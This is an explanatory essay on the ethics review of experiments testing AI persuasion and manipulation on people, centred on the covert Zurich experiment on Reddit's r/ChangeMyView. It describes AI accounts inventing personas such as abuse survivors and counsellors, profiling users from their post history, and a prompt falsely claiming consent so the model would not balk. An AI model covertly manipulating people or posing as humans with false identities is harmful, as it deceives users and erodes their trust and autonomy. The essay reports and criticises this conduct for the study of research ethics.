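# Ethics Review of Experiments That Test AI Persuasion and Manipulation on People

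## What these experiments do and how research on people is reviewed

An AI persuasion experiment exposes people to messages or conversations written by an artificial intelligence system and meant to change what they believe or do, then measures the change. Academic researchers, AI companies and government laboratories run these experiments to learn how much a chatbot can influence opinions, purchases, donations or votes, and testing one on real people is the most direct way to find out. Because these people are research subjects, a review committee normally examines the plan before the study starts. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in much of Europe it is called a research ethics committee.

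### Three ways to run the experiment

Most of the evidence comes from online surveys. Paid participants state their view on a question, exchange typed messages with a chatbot, and state their view again. A computer randomly assigns some to a chatbot instructed to change their mind and others to a comparison group that gets no persuasion, so that a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies of this kind. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, the three studies together covered over 76,000 participants, 19 AI models and more than 700 political issues.

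Other researchers build the persuasion into a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. They put the instruction to persuade in the system prompt, a standing text that the developer gives the model and the user does not see. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this with a chatbot they built in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Users in such a study may know that they are taking part in research without knowing what it is about.

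The remaining design is the covert field experiment, which studies people in an everyday setting without their knowledge. In this design, AI accounts post in a real online forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments that remain from one such experiment, which researchers ran on Reddit's debating forum r/ChangeMyView without its users' consent and later discontinued.

### AI against expert persuaders

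*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) shows how much the survey design can measure. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers recruited these people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant typed back and forth with either an AI model or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which.

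In three of the experiments, the conversation was about one of ten British policy questions. Participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human opponents included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and the researchers offered cash bonuses of £1,000 to motivate them. The AI systems were more persuasive than all of these groups, beating the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written at key moments, still trailed by 4.1 points.

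The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, about 55 words and a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think the quantity of information explains the AI's usual advantage, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The total number of claims predicted the change in attitude better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A committee therefore cannot assume that participants will notice and discount false claims.

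The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

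A follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

Results like these make people want more realistic studies, because it is hard to tell how much of the effect would persist outside a survey. The participants had volunteered, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that it would be hard to get that much attention from people who aren't paid for it. Simon's (2026) main argument for calm, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, is that a persuader must first get someone's attention, which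 is harder than being persuasive. Surveys could also underestimate the effect. Velez and colleagues point out that people may trust a familiar assistant more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a questionnaire, and may hear from that assistant for weeks.

A government deciding whether to regulate AI persuasion would like to know which of these errors is larger. To find out, researchers have to observe people in their ordinary lives, which raises an ethical problem. Survey participants know they are in a study and have agreed to take part, but the more closely an experiment resembles ordinary life, the less likely its subjects are to know they are being studied.

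### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A chatbot persuades when it argues for a higher minimum wage by citing real employment studies. Manipulation works by deceiving people or by getting around their judgement, as when the chatbot tells a lonely user that it will feel abandoned unless they support the higher wage. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as the chatbot would do if it invented an employment study.

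Researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) use it to cover manipulation as well as honest influence, and call the honest kind "rational persuasion". A paper with "persuasion" in its title may well have tested manipulation. They also doubt that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is always clear, giving the example of selectively used facts, which can create a slanted picture even when every statement is true.

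Some researchers study manipulation directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition, it was told to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A comparison group read information cards, which were also slanted towards one side.

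Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which undermines a person's ability to reason. Outcome harm is the bad belief or decision that may follow. In their results, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. If process harm is real, a study wrongs its participants to some degree even when the manipulation fails, so researchers cannot defend it in ethics review just by pointing to a small effect.

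Researchers may also deceive participants, apart from anything the chatbot does. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking with an AI, and some received potentially false claims from it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. A committee has to review both the conversation script and what participants are told about the study, because approving one does not make the other acceptable.

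### Where review committees come from

A review committee decides whether a study on people may go ahead and on what terms. These committees are usually part of the institution doing the research, and one project can need approval from several. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from a departmental committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. DeepMind's own committee, chaired by independent academics, reviewed the DeepMind study.

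The principles that American committees apply grew out of abuses in medicine. The Nuremberg trials after the Second World War produced a code for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, researchers in the United States left poor, rural black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment had become generally available. The National Research Act of 1974 created a national commission to identify principles for research on people, and the commission set out three in the Belmont Report (1979). Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less capable, and it leads to the requirement of informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the harms as much as possible, so someone has to assess the risks. Justice concerns who bears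 the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it affects how researchers choose participants. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), these principles remain the basis of its regulations.

AI persuasion experiments are most in tension with the Belmont principle of respect for persons. Under this principle, it is disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgement, unless there are compelling reasons. The principle of justice also applies, because the commission that wrote the Belmont Report warned against choosing subjects for their "manipulability". A team that recruits the people whom a chatbot can most easily sway should be able to explain why the research question requires them.

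The commission wrote the Belmont principles for biomedical and behavioural research. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy on "social experimentation", which it thought a successor body should address. Releasing AI accounts into a public forum looks a good deal like social experimentation, and the Belmont principles, which mostly concern individual subjects, give limited help in deciding what researchers owe to the forum as a group.

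### What a committee can decide

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS publishes a set of flow charts, *Decision Charts 2018*, that put the questions in order, beginning with whether the rule covers the activity at all and going on to whether the study fits an exemption. A proposal can end up in any of these places:

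- Not covered. The rule concerns systematic investigations that aim at generalisable knowledge and that involve living people, either through some contact with them or through their identifiable private information. Journalism falls outside it. A conversation with an experimental chatbot falls inside, because the definition of an intervention includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes.
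- Exempt. The study fits a listed low-risk category and so escapes most of the rule's requirements, including ongoing committee review, though it must stay within the conditions of its category. One category is the benign behavioural intervention, a brief and harmless procedure with adults who agree beforehand to take part. The committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the conspiracy experiments exempt.
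- Expedited review. The chair or an experienced member reviews the study in place of the whole committee. This route is for listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- Full review. The committee discusses the study at a meeting, and a majority of the members present must vote for it. Under the section on *IRB review of research* (2020), the committee may also make approval depend on changes, for instance to the consent form or the chatbot's instructions.
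- Refusal. The committee must give its reasons in writing and allow the researcher to respond in writing or in person, a requirement that FindLaw reproduces from another agency's version of the same rule.

### The trouble with telling people

Informed consent ordinarily means telling people what will happen to them, but in an AI persuasion experiment this can distort the results. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to change their mind about rent control may argue back harder than usual, or may give way to please the researchers. To avoid this kind of effect, Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether they thought their conversation partner was human. Most people took part in several conversations, and the question might have affected the later ones.

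The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from participants if doing so is "truly necessary" to the goals of the study, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants, where appropriate, and give them the results. Researchers must answer direct questions truthfully. The commission also asked reviewers to distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from those in which it would only inconvenience the investigator.

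In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people toward sponsored products, and whether telling people about the promotion reduced the effect. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to push those books. Another group used the same kind of chatbot, but were warned beforehand that it would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In this group, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unwarned group.

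This evidence is weaker than it may look. With about 400 people in each group, the result is compatible with the warning having no effect or causing a drop of ten points, and readers choosing a novel may be less on their guard than voters discussing immigration. Still, more than half of the people who had been told what the chatbot was doing went along with it, so a researcher who claimed that secrecy was necessary to find any effect would have been wrong. A committee that hears the same argument about a new study can ask for a small pilot with a warned group before it lets the researchers withhold this information from participants.

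## The Reddit experiment of 2024 and 2025

The team behind the best-known covert field experiment on AI persuasion also argued that secrecy was necessary. From November 2024 to March 2025, the anonymous researchers, who had links to the University of Zurich, used AI to write comments for Reddit's debating forum r/ChangeMyView and posted them as though people had written them. A university review committee had seen the plan and advised the team to follow the platform's rules. The team broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, told the moderators only afterwards, and later decided not to publish its results. Something went wrong at nearly every step of the review, from the original application to the debriefing.

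### How the experiment worked

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million members. A user posts an opinion and explains it, and other users try to argue the poster out of it. Under the forum's rules, every direct reply to a post has to challenge at least part of the stated view. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change. The researchers used deltas as their measure of persuasion, so they could score a comment without asking anyone a question.

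They describe the procedure in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they circulated without their names. Software did most of the work, in this order:

1. An AI model with web search read each new post and rejected any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one of the models writing the comments had no later training data.
2. A program assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
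3. If the post was in the personalised condition, another model read its author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The AI wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. A model acting as judge compared the candidates in a knockout tournament and picked a winner.
6. A partly automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

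In the generic condition, the AI received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the guesses about the author. The researchers used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in both conditions. For the third condition, which they called "community aligned", they trained a version of GPT-4o further on old comments that had earned deltas, so that it would learn the forum's style and unwritten norms. A member of the team read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful or unethical.

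The researchers told the model in its profiling instruction that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". 404 Media printed the instruction in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. No user had consented to anything. The researchers probably wrote this to stop the model from refusing the task, though they have not explained it.

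The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes the other instruction, which covered the replies, from a document of planned prompts that Raphael Wimmer had found. The AI could use any persuasive strategy except deception and lying about facts and real events, but it was "allowed to make up a persona" and to share details of that persona's past. A committee that read only a summary saying that the AI must not deceive people would not have known that the AI was allowed to lie about who it was.

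### The invented people

The AI made heavy use of this permission. In one comment reproduced in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, it posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and described what happened to him at 15 and how he feels about it two decades later. In others it posed as a black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The forum moderators' announcement of 26 April 2025, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), lists more examples, including a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In Willison's milder but perhaps more typical example, the AI invented a Hispanic wife, her parents from El Salvador, and her relatives' immigration history to win an argument about immigration.

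After the moderators' announcement, Reddit allowed them to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed analysed the archive in June 2026 and found that the AI claimed some identity for itself in 657 of 1,532 comments, or 42.9%. These included social, professional and experiential identities, so a claim to be a lawyer counted along with a claim to have survived abuse. All these claims were false, because an AI model has no job, family or childhood. In 46.1% of the comments, the AI referred to the identity of the person it was addressing or of some other group, and in 67.2% it did this, claimed an identity for itself, or both. It appealed to personal experience far more often than to formal credentials, which appeared in only 3.9% of comments.

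These percentages are approximate because another AI model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 50 comments labelled as containing identity claims or references and 50 labelled as not, and found no systematic errors. The archive does not record which condition a comment belonged to, so it can't show whether the AI invented more when it had a profile of its target. Jaidka and Ahmed's comparison with human users is weaker. They report disagreement or correction in 93.3% of the AI's comments, well above the level in human comments, but their human figures come from earlier studies rather than the same discussions. Some of the difference may also come from the rule that direct replies must challenge the post.

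The 42.9% figure also shows a gap in the human check. Reviewers read every comment and let through hundreds with invented identities, so they cannot have considered an invented identity a reason to block a comment. The check may have caught other problems, such as insults or dangerous advice, but it did not prevent the deception that later caused most of the anger.

### The results

The team commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. The table gives the share of AI comments on those 478 posts that earned a delta, with the researchers' 95% confidence intervals. The last column is a pessimistic recalculation, explained below.

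| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Share if no discarded post had produced a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.08 |
| AI, generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.08 |
| AI, community aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Human users | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | |

On these figures, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as the average human comment. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI had a higher persuasion rate than about 99% of these users and 98% of a smaller group of experts, who had each collected at least 30 deltas.

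The discarded posts are a serious problem for this result. A post's author or a moderator could delete it after the AI had commented, so deletion may have depended on how the discussion went. If people who found the replies irritating or unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the researchers would have excluded many of the AI's failures. The bias could also run the other way if some people deleted posts because they no longer believed what they had written. The researchers do not report how many posts each condition lost or why.

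If none of the 583 discarded posts had earned a delta, and each condition had lost the same proportion of its posts, the AI's rates would fall by more than half, to the lower bounds in the last column. They would still be higher than the human rate, though only slightly for the community-aligned model. This calculation is biased against the AI because it makes no similar deduction from the human figure. The AI therefore probably did better than the average commenter, but the "three to six times" figure deserves little confidence.

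Even without the deletions, this would have been a flawed comparison of AI with people. A human user normally writes one reply, whereas the AI's reply was chosen as the best of 16. Willison also points out that the AI could invent whatever life story suited the argument. Debaters who can make things up about themselves may beat those who stick to the truth, whether they are people or machines. The researchers had no condition in which the AI argued without personas, so their data cannot separate the effect of invented life stories from the effect of using AI. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that some of the "human" comments may also have come from users who were relying on AI.

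The direction of the result is still believable. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants had agreed to take part in a study, later found that AI could beat even expert human persuaders. But a delta is a weaker measure than theirs because it is a public gesture made during a discussion, with no rating of the person's opinion beforehand and no follow-up to see whether the change lasted.

The comparison between the personalised and generic conditions is more useful to a review committee. Profiling people from their posting history was the most intrusive part of the design. The success rate was 0.180 with profiling and 0.168 without it, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with 478 observations. The researchers could have dropped the profiling and still obtained their main result, although a larger study might find that profiling has a modest benefit.

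The researchers also wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might be behind the comments, and took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. However, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts the team tried to launch, hiding their posts from everyone else without closing the accounts.

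### How many comments and accounts there were

Published figures for the size of the experiment differ. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, the Washington Post gives about 1,700, citing the moderators, and the archive contains 1,532. The archive was released later and contains only the comments that remained, so the simplest explanation for the 250 or so missing comments is that someone had removed them before it was compiled. No public list of the missing comments exists to confirm this.

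Neither total should match the 1,061 posts in the extended abstract. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, and they counted only posts that had received an experimental treatment. The archive's comments come from 1,515 threads in five forums, so some were presumably not experimental treatments.

The team launched 34 accounts, and 13 were left after Reddit's shadow bans. The moderators listed only those 13 in their announcement. The archive's 1,532 comments come from 33 accounts, so some must be from accounts that Reddit had hidden, and forum members may never have seen them all. The surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined total, because four months at that rate comes to between 1,200 and 1,800 comments, whereas 13 accounts each posting that often would have produced more than 15,000.

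For most purposes, the best figure is 1,783 for what the team posted, 1,532 for what other people have been able to read, and 478 for the evidence behind the persuasion rates.

### What the committee was asked and what it advised

The researchers submitted the study to the Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, seven months before it began. The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions about values. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it was the only one that involved AI bots.

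Bundling several studies into one application may have affected the review. The researchers later told the moderators about a provision that allowed group applications even when the details of each study were not yet fully defined. This is convenient for a team planning a long research programme, but a committee can end up reviewing what the researchers intend to study before they have settled how. In this study, the most objectionable details turned out to be the profiling and the personas.

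The committee recognized that the Reddit study was different and told the researchers that it was "exceptionally challenging." It recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university quoted these recommendations to reporters a year later. The researchers did not heed them, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review’* (2025).

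The researchers probably could not have followed the committee's recommendation about rules and still run the study, because the forum banned undisclosed AI content and they believed that disclosing the AI would make the experiment unworkable. The committee nevertheless left them free to go ahead. If it had instead asked how they would post undisclosed AI comments in a forum that banned them, the conflict would have come out in April 2024.

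In the extended abstract, the researchers nevertheless wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01. The university says that its committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. The Atlantic, citing the university, reports that the committee has no power to reject a study. Both accounts can be literally true, since the committee reviewed the application, issued a number and did not try to stop the study. But most readers of a scientific paper take "approved" to mean that the committee could have rejected the study and chose not to. The researchers did not mention in the abstract that this committee lacked that power and had expressed serious reservations.

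According to the CMV Mod Team, the experiment also changed after the review. The committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it first. If that is right, the approval did not cover the part of the experiment that users found most invasive. The university also says that the lead researcher had left its employment before the study started, which raises the question of whose rules applied.

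### Disclosure and aftermath

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and presented the message as a disclosure step in an approved study. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologised, but said the importance of the topic had made the experiment necessary. They supplied a draft of their results and a list of accounts. They wanted to debrief the forum by announcing the experiment to its members. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile response.

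The moderators complained to the university and waited for an answer before telling the members. They asked the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, examine how the study had passed review, strengthen its oversight of AI experiments on people, and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users in a study.

The chair of the committee replied that there had been a careful investigation and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee would apply stricter scrutiny in future and coordinate with communities before experiments of this kind. It had no legal authority to prevent publication and did not think publication should be prevented. It believed the project had produced important insights and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

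The moderators found this unsatisfactory and published their account on 26 April. On 28 April Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that Reddit had banned all the accounts involved and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By the next day the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The timing suggests that public anger and the threat of legal action prevented publication, which the committee had said it could not do.

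The researchers later apologized more fully. Swissinfo quotes them as offering a "full and deeply felt apology" and regretting the discomfort the study may have caused. Giovanni Spitale, another Zurich scholar, studies AI disinformation and opposed the experiment. He showed The Atlantic a message in which one of the researchers reported receiving dozens of death threats and asked him to keep the researcher's identity secret.

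In April 2025, the university said that it would investigate the events and review its assessment procedures. When Swissinfo reported on the case, the internal inquiry was still open, Reddit had not publicly specified its legal demands, and Zurich's data protection commissioner had not decided whether to formally investigate the profiling. No outcome of any of these appears to have been made public since, and the university does not seem to have published the stricter procedure that its committee said it would adopt. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had refined its automated detection tools. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

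### Whether secrecy was necessary

The researchers had a real argument for testing people without their knowledge. Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, whereas malicious groups can already run covert accounts without asking anyone. The researchers argued that measuring how well such accounts work requires subjects who are unaware, as they would be in a real influence campaign. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told The Washington Post that deception can be justified in research of high social value, although she thought this team should have engaged with the community when planning the study.

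The moderators answered that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions, without posting in the forum. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people.

This answer is only partly convincing. A test on downloaded discussions can measure the quality of an argument, but not whether members of a live forum would notice the bots or trust an invented survivor. More realistic experiments are possible with less drastic methods. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 participants, found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had a very small effect. It studied a chatbot used as an assistant, not a stranger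 in a debate, so it does not replace the Reddit experiment. But it weakens the claim that research on persuading people without their knowledge has to take place in somebody else's community.

Even if users had to be unaware of the experiment, that does not justify the researchers' failure to ask the moderators for permission, because asking them would not have told the users anything. The moderators say that they would have refused, and the researchers may well have expected this, but an expected refusal is not a scientific reason for not asking. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in, but said that it would not accept the active manipulation of its members.

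### Whether the risks were minimal

The researchers described their study as low-risk, and they had some grounds for this. The people who posted on r/ChangeMyView had invited strangers to argue with them. Many of the topics were ordinary, such as dangerous dogs and the cost of housing. The team posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000. Anyone who uses Reddit also runs some risk of being lied to. The committee had most of this information when it called the risks minimal after its investigation. None of the published accounts identifies a user who suffered lasting psychological harm.

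However, nobody was looking for such a user. The researchers counted deltas and votes, but they report no measure of distress and no attempt to follow up with the people they had replied to, so the absence of known injuries is weak evidence that there were none. The researchers' assurance that no comment advocated a harmful position is also doubtful. The Atlantic found that in one discussion the AI had argued there was some merit in the conspiracy theory that controlled demolition brought down the buildings destroyed on 11 September 2001.

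The personas are the strongest objection to the minimal-risk finding. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that imitating a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Someone who has been abused might tell a supposed fellow survivor or counsellor things they would tell almost nobody else. Hurst admitted that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that the AI would adopt such roles.

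A committee could have foreseen the invented personas by reading the instructions to the AI, which explicitly permitted them. The university has not said whether its committee saw those instructions. They may not have existed in April 2024, since the team changed its approach after the review. In that case, the committee would have needed to see the revised plan, including the instructions, before the team posted its first comment.

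Some of the damage was to the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots on r/ChangeMyView, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that he had joined after leaving most other social media, because he had found "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", and that the experiment left him feeling violated. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, cited users' reactions as evidence of harm. She also compared the case with Facebook's 2012 experiment, in which the company altered people's news feeds to study their moods, and thought that the Reddit users had taken theirs far more personally.

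The loss of trust in the forum was a harm, even if the bots only exposed that the members' trust was already misplaced. Anyone could have been running AI accounts there, which would be a good reason to warn the members. The committee gave trauma as its example of a risk, and there is no sign in its finding that it weighed the effect on the forum as a whole.

### Whether the results should have been published

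The committee argued for publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. The moderators replied that publication rewards researchers, so allowing it would encourage other teams to treat online communities in the same way. They thought blocking the paper was a reasonable penalty.

Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". The discarded posts and the unmeasured effect of the personas support his criticism. Because the design could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying, the experiment produced less knowledge to justify its risks.

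That is a stronger reason to demand a better design before the study begins than to withhold the data afterwards. Publishing the full data would have let other people test how much the deletions distorted the persuasion rates, and might have shown that the effect was much smaller than reported in the headlines. The claim that AI can be six times as persuasive as a human on Reddit has circulated since April 2025, supported only by an extended abstract whose authors have withdrawn from the discussion.

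## Finding which rules and which committee apply across borders

Researchers at a Swiss university planned the Reddit experiment and ran it on an American company's website, using American companies' AI models, on people who could have been living anywhere. Many AI persuasion experiments cross borders because a small team can rent a model and find participants over the internet. A local review committee can settle only some of the legal and ethical questions, so the researchers have to find out who settles the others.

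### Listing the places

A team can work through the problem in this order:

1. List where each researcher is employed, where the participants live, where the platform or recruitment company is based, and which countries host the servers that run the model and store the data. Add the funder and the intended journal, because either can insist on ethics review.
2. For each country, look up the rules on research with people and the rules on personal data and AI. These are usually separate laws with separate authorities.
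3. Find out what makes each rule apply. It may be the source of the money, the topic of the study, the researcher's employer or the location of the participants.
4. Ask what would happen if the researchers ignored the decision. A committee's answer may be a legal authorisation, a condition of employment or a grant, or only advice.
5. Write down who will be responsible for the study if a researcher changes jobs.

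Approval from a committee in one country does not remove another country's requirements, so the team has to satisfy every rule that applies. The table shows which rules apply to the Reddit experiment.

| Who or what | In the Reddit experiment | Rules to check | What the responsible body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' employer | University of Zurich when the team applied, unclear afterwards | University policy and faculty committee | Give an opinion |
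| Participants | Reddit users in unknown countries | Local research rules, data protection law, the EU AI Act | Data protection authorities could order the team to stop using the data |
| Platform | Reddit, in the United States | User agreement and forum rules | Ban the accounts |
| AI models | Three models from American developers | Terms of use, rules on sending personal data abroad | A company hosting a model could cut off access |
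| Journal | None had accepted the results | Proof of ethics review | Refuse the paper |

Reddit is the only one of these bodies known to have interfered with the experiment while it was running. It hid most of the team's accounts.

### Swiss law and the Zurich policy

Switzerland's Human Research Act, in force since 2014, applies only to research on human diseases and on the structure and functioning of the human body. Such studies need approval from a cantonal ethics committee before they start. Zurich's committee, the Kantonale Ethikkommission Zürich, also serves Glarus, Graubünden, Schaffhausen and Liechtenstein, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht KEK ZH 2025* (2026).

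Whether the Act applies depends on the aim of the research. The faculty committee that saw the Reddit plan explains this to applicants in the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). By its criteria, an experiment on whether a chatbot can relieve depression would fall under the Act, because depression is a disease. An experiment on whether a chatbot can persuade people to stop smoking generally would not, unless the researchers also want to learn something about the body, because the committee classes smoking as behaviour. The committee says the boundary is still unclear for a considerable part of the faculty's research and recommends asking the cantonal committee in doubtful cases.

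Studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside the Act, according to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018). Studies of opinions about rent or immigration are clearly outside it. Whether the Act applies depends on the study's aim, so an experiment can badly upset its subjects and still not be covered.

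The same university policy lists kinds of experiment that can harm people even though the Act does not cover them, including studies that deliberately deceive their subjects and studies whose subjects don't know they are in an experiment. The Reddit experiment fell into both categories. But the policy only offers a review for these studies, which researchers can request as a precaution or because a funder or publisher demands it. Each faculty must provide a committee, normally with at least five members, one of them from outside the faculty, and the review may take no longer than two months.

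The faculty committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a project a positive, conditionally positive, or negative opinion. The committee could therefore have given the Reddit plan a negative opinion, but no clause in the rules obliges researchers to obey such an opinion. A team that receives a negative opinion can revise the project and apply again.

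The procedure for changes is also weak. Under the 2025 guide, a team with a group application must apply again only if a change turns an answer on the faculty's ethics checklist from "no" to "yes", and the researchers check this themselves. The Reddit team presumably had to answer "yes" from the start to the questions about unaware and deceived participants. Switching from arguments based on values to arguments based on a profile of the user might not have changed any answer. If the same wording applied in 2024, the team may have followed the committee's rules when it made the change that users found most invasive.

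The 2018 policy still seems to be in force, since the University of Zurich's web page for researchers, *Research involving Human Beings*, still linked to it in May 2026. On that page, the university says that ethical review is necessary in most cases, but also that no law requires it for projects outside the Human Research Act. Both statements can be true, because most of the pressure to get a review comes from funders and journals. A researcher who has private money and is willing to post results online can avoid that pressure.

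### What Zurich has changed

The faculty has changed the checklist that researchers fill in before collecting data to decide whether to apply for ethics review. The spring 2026 version, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about participants who belong to a platform or population with its own norms or guidelines. According to the notes, which specifically mention online platforms, researchers often need to work with representatives of the group. Researchers may depart from local rules, but they must weigh and justify each departure. An apparently earlier version with the same title, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), has no such question. The faculty probably added the question because of the Reddit experiment, though it has not said so.

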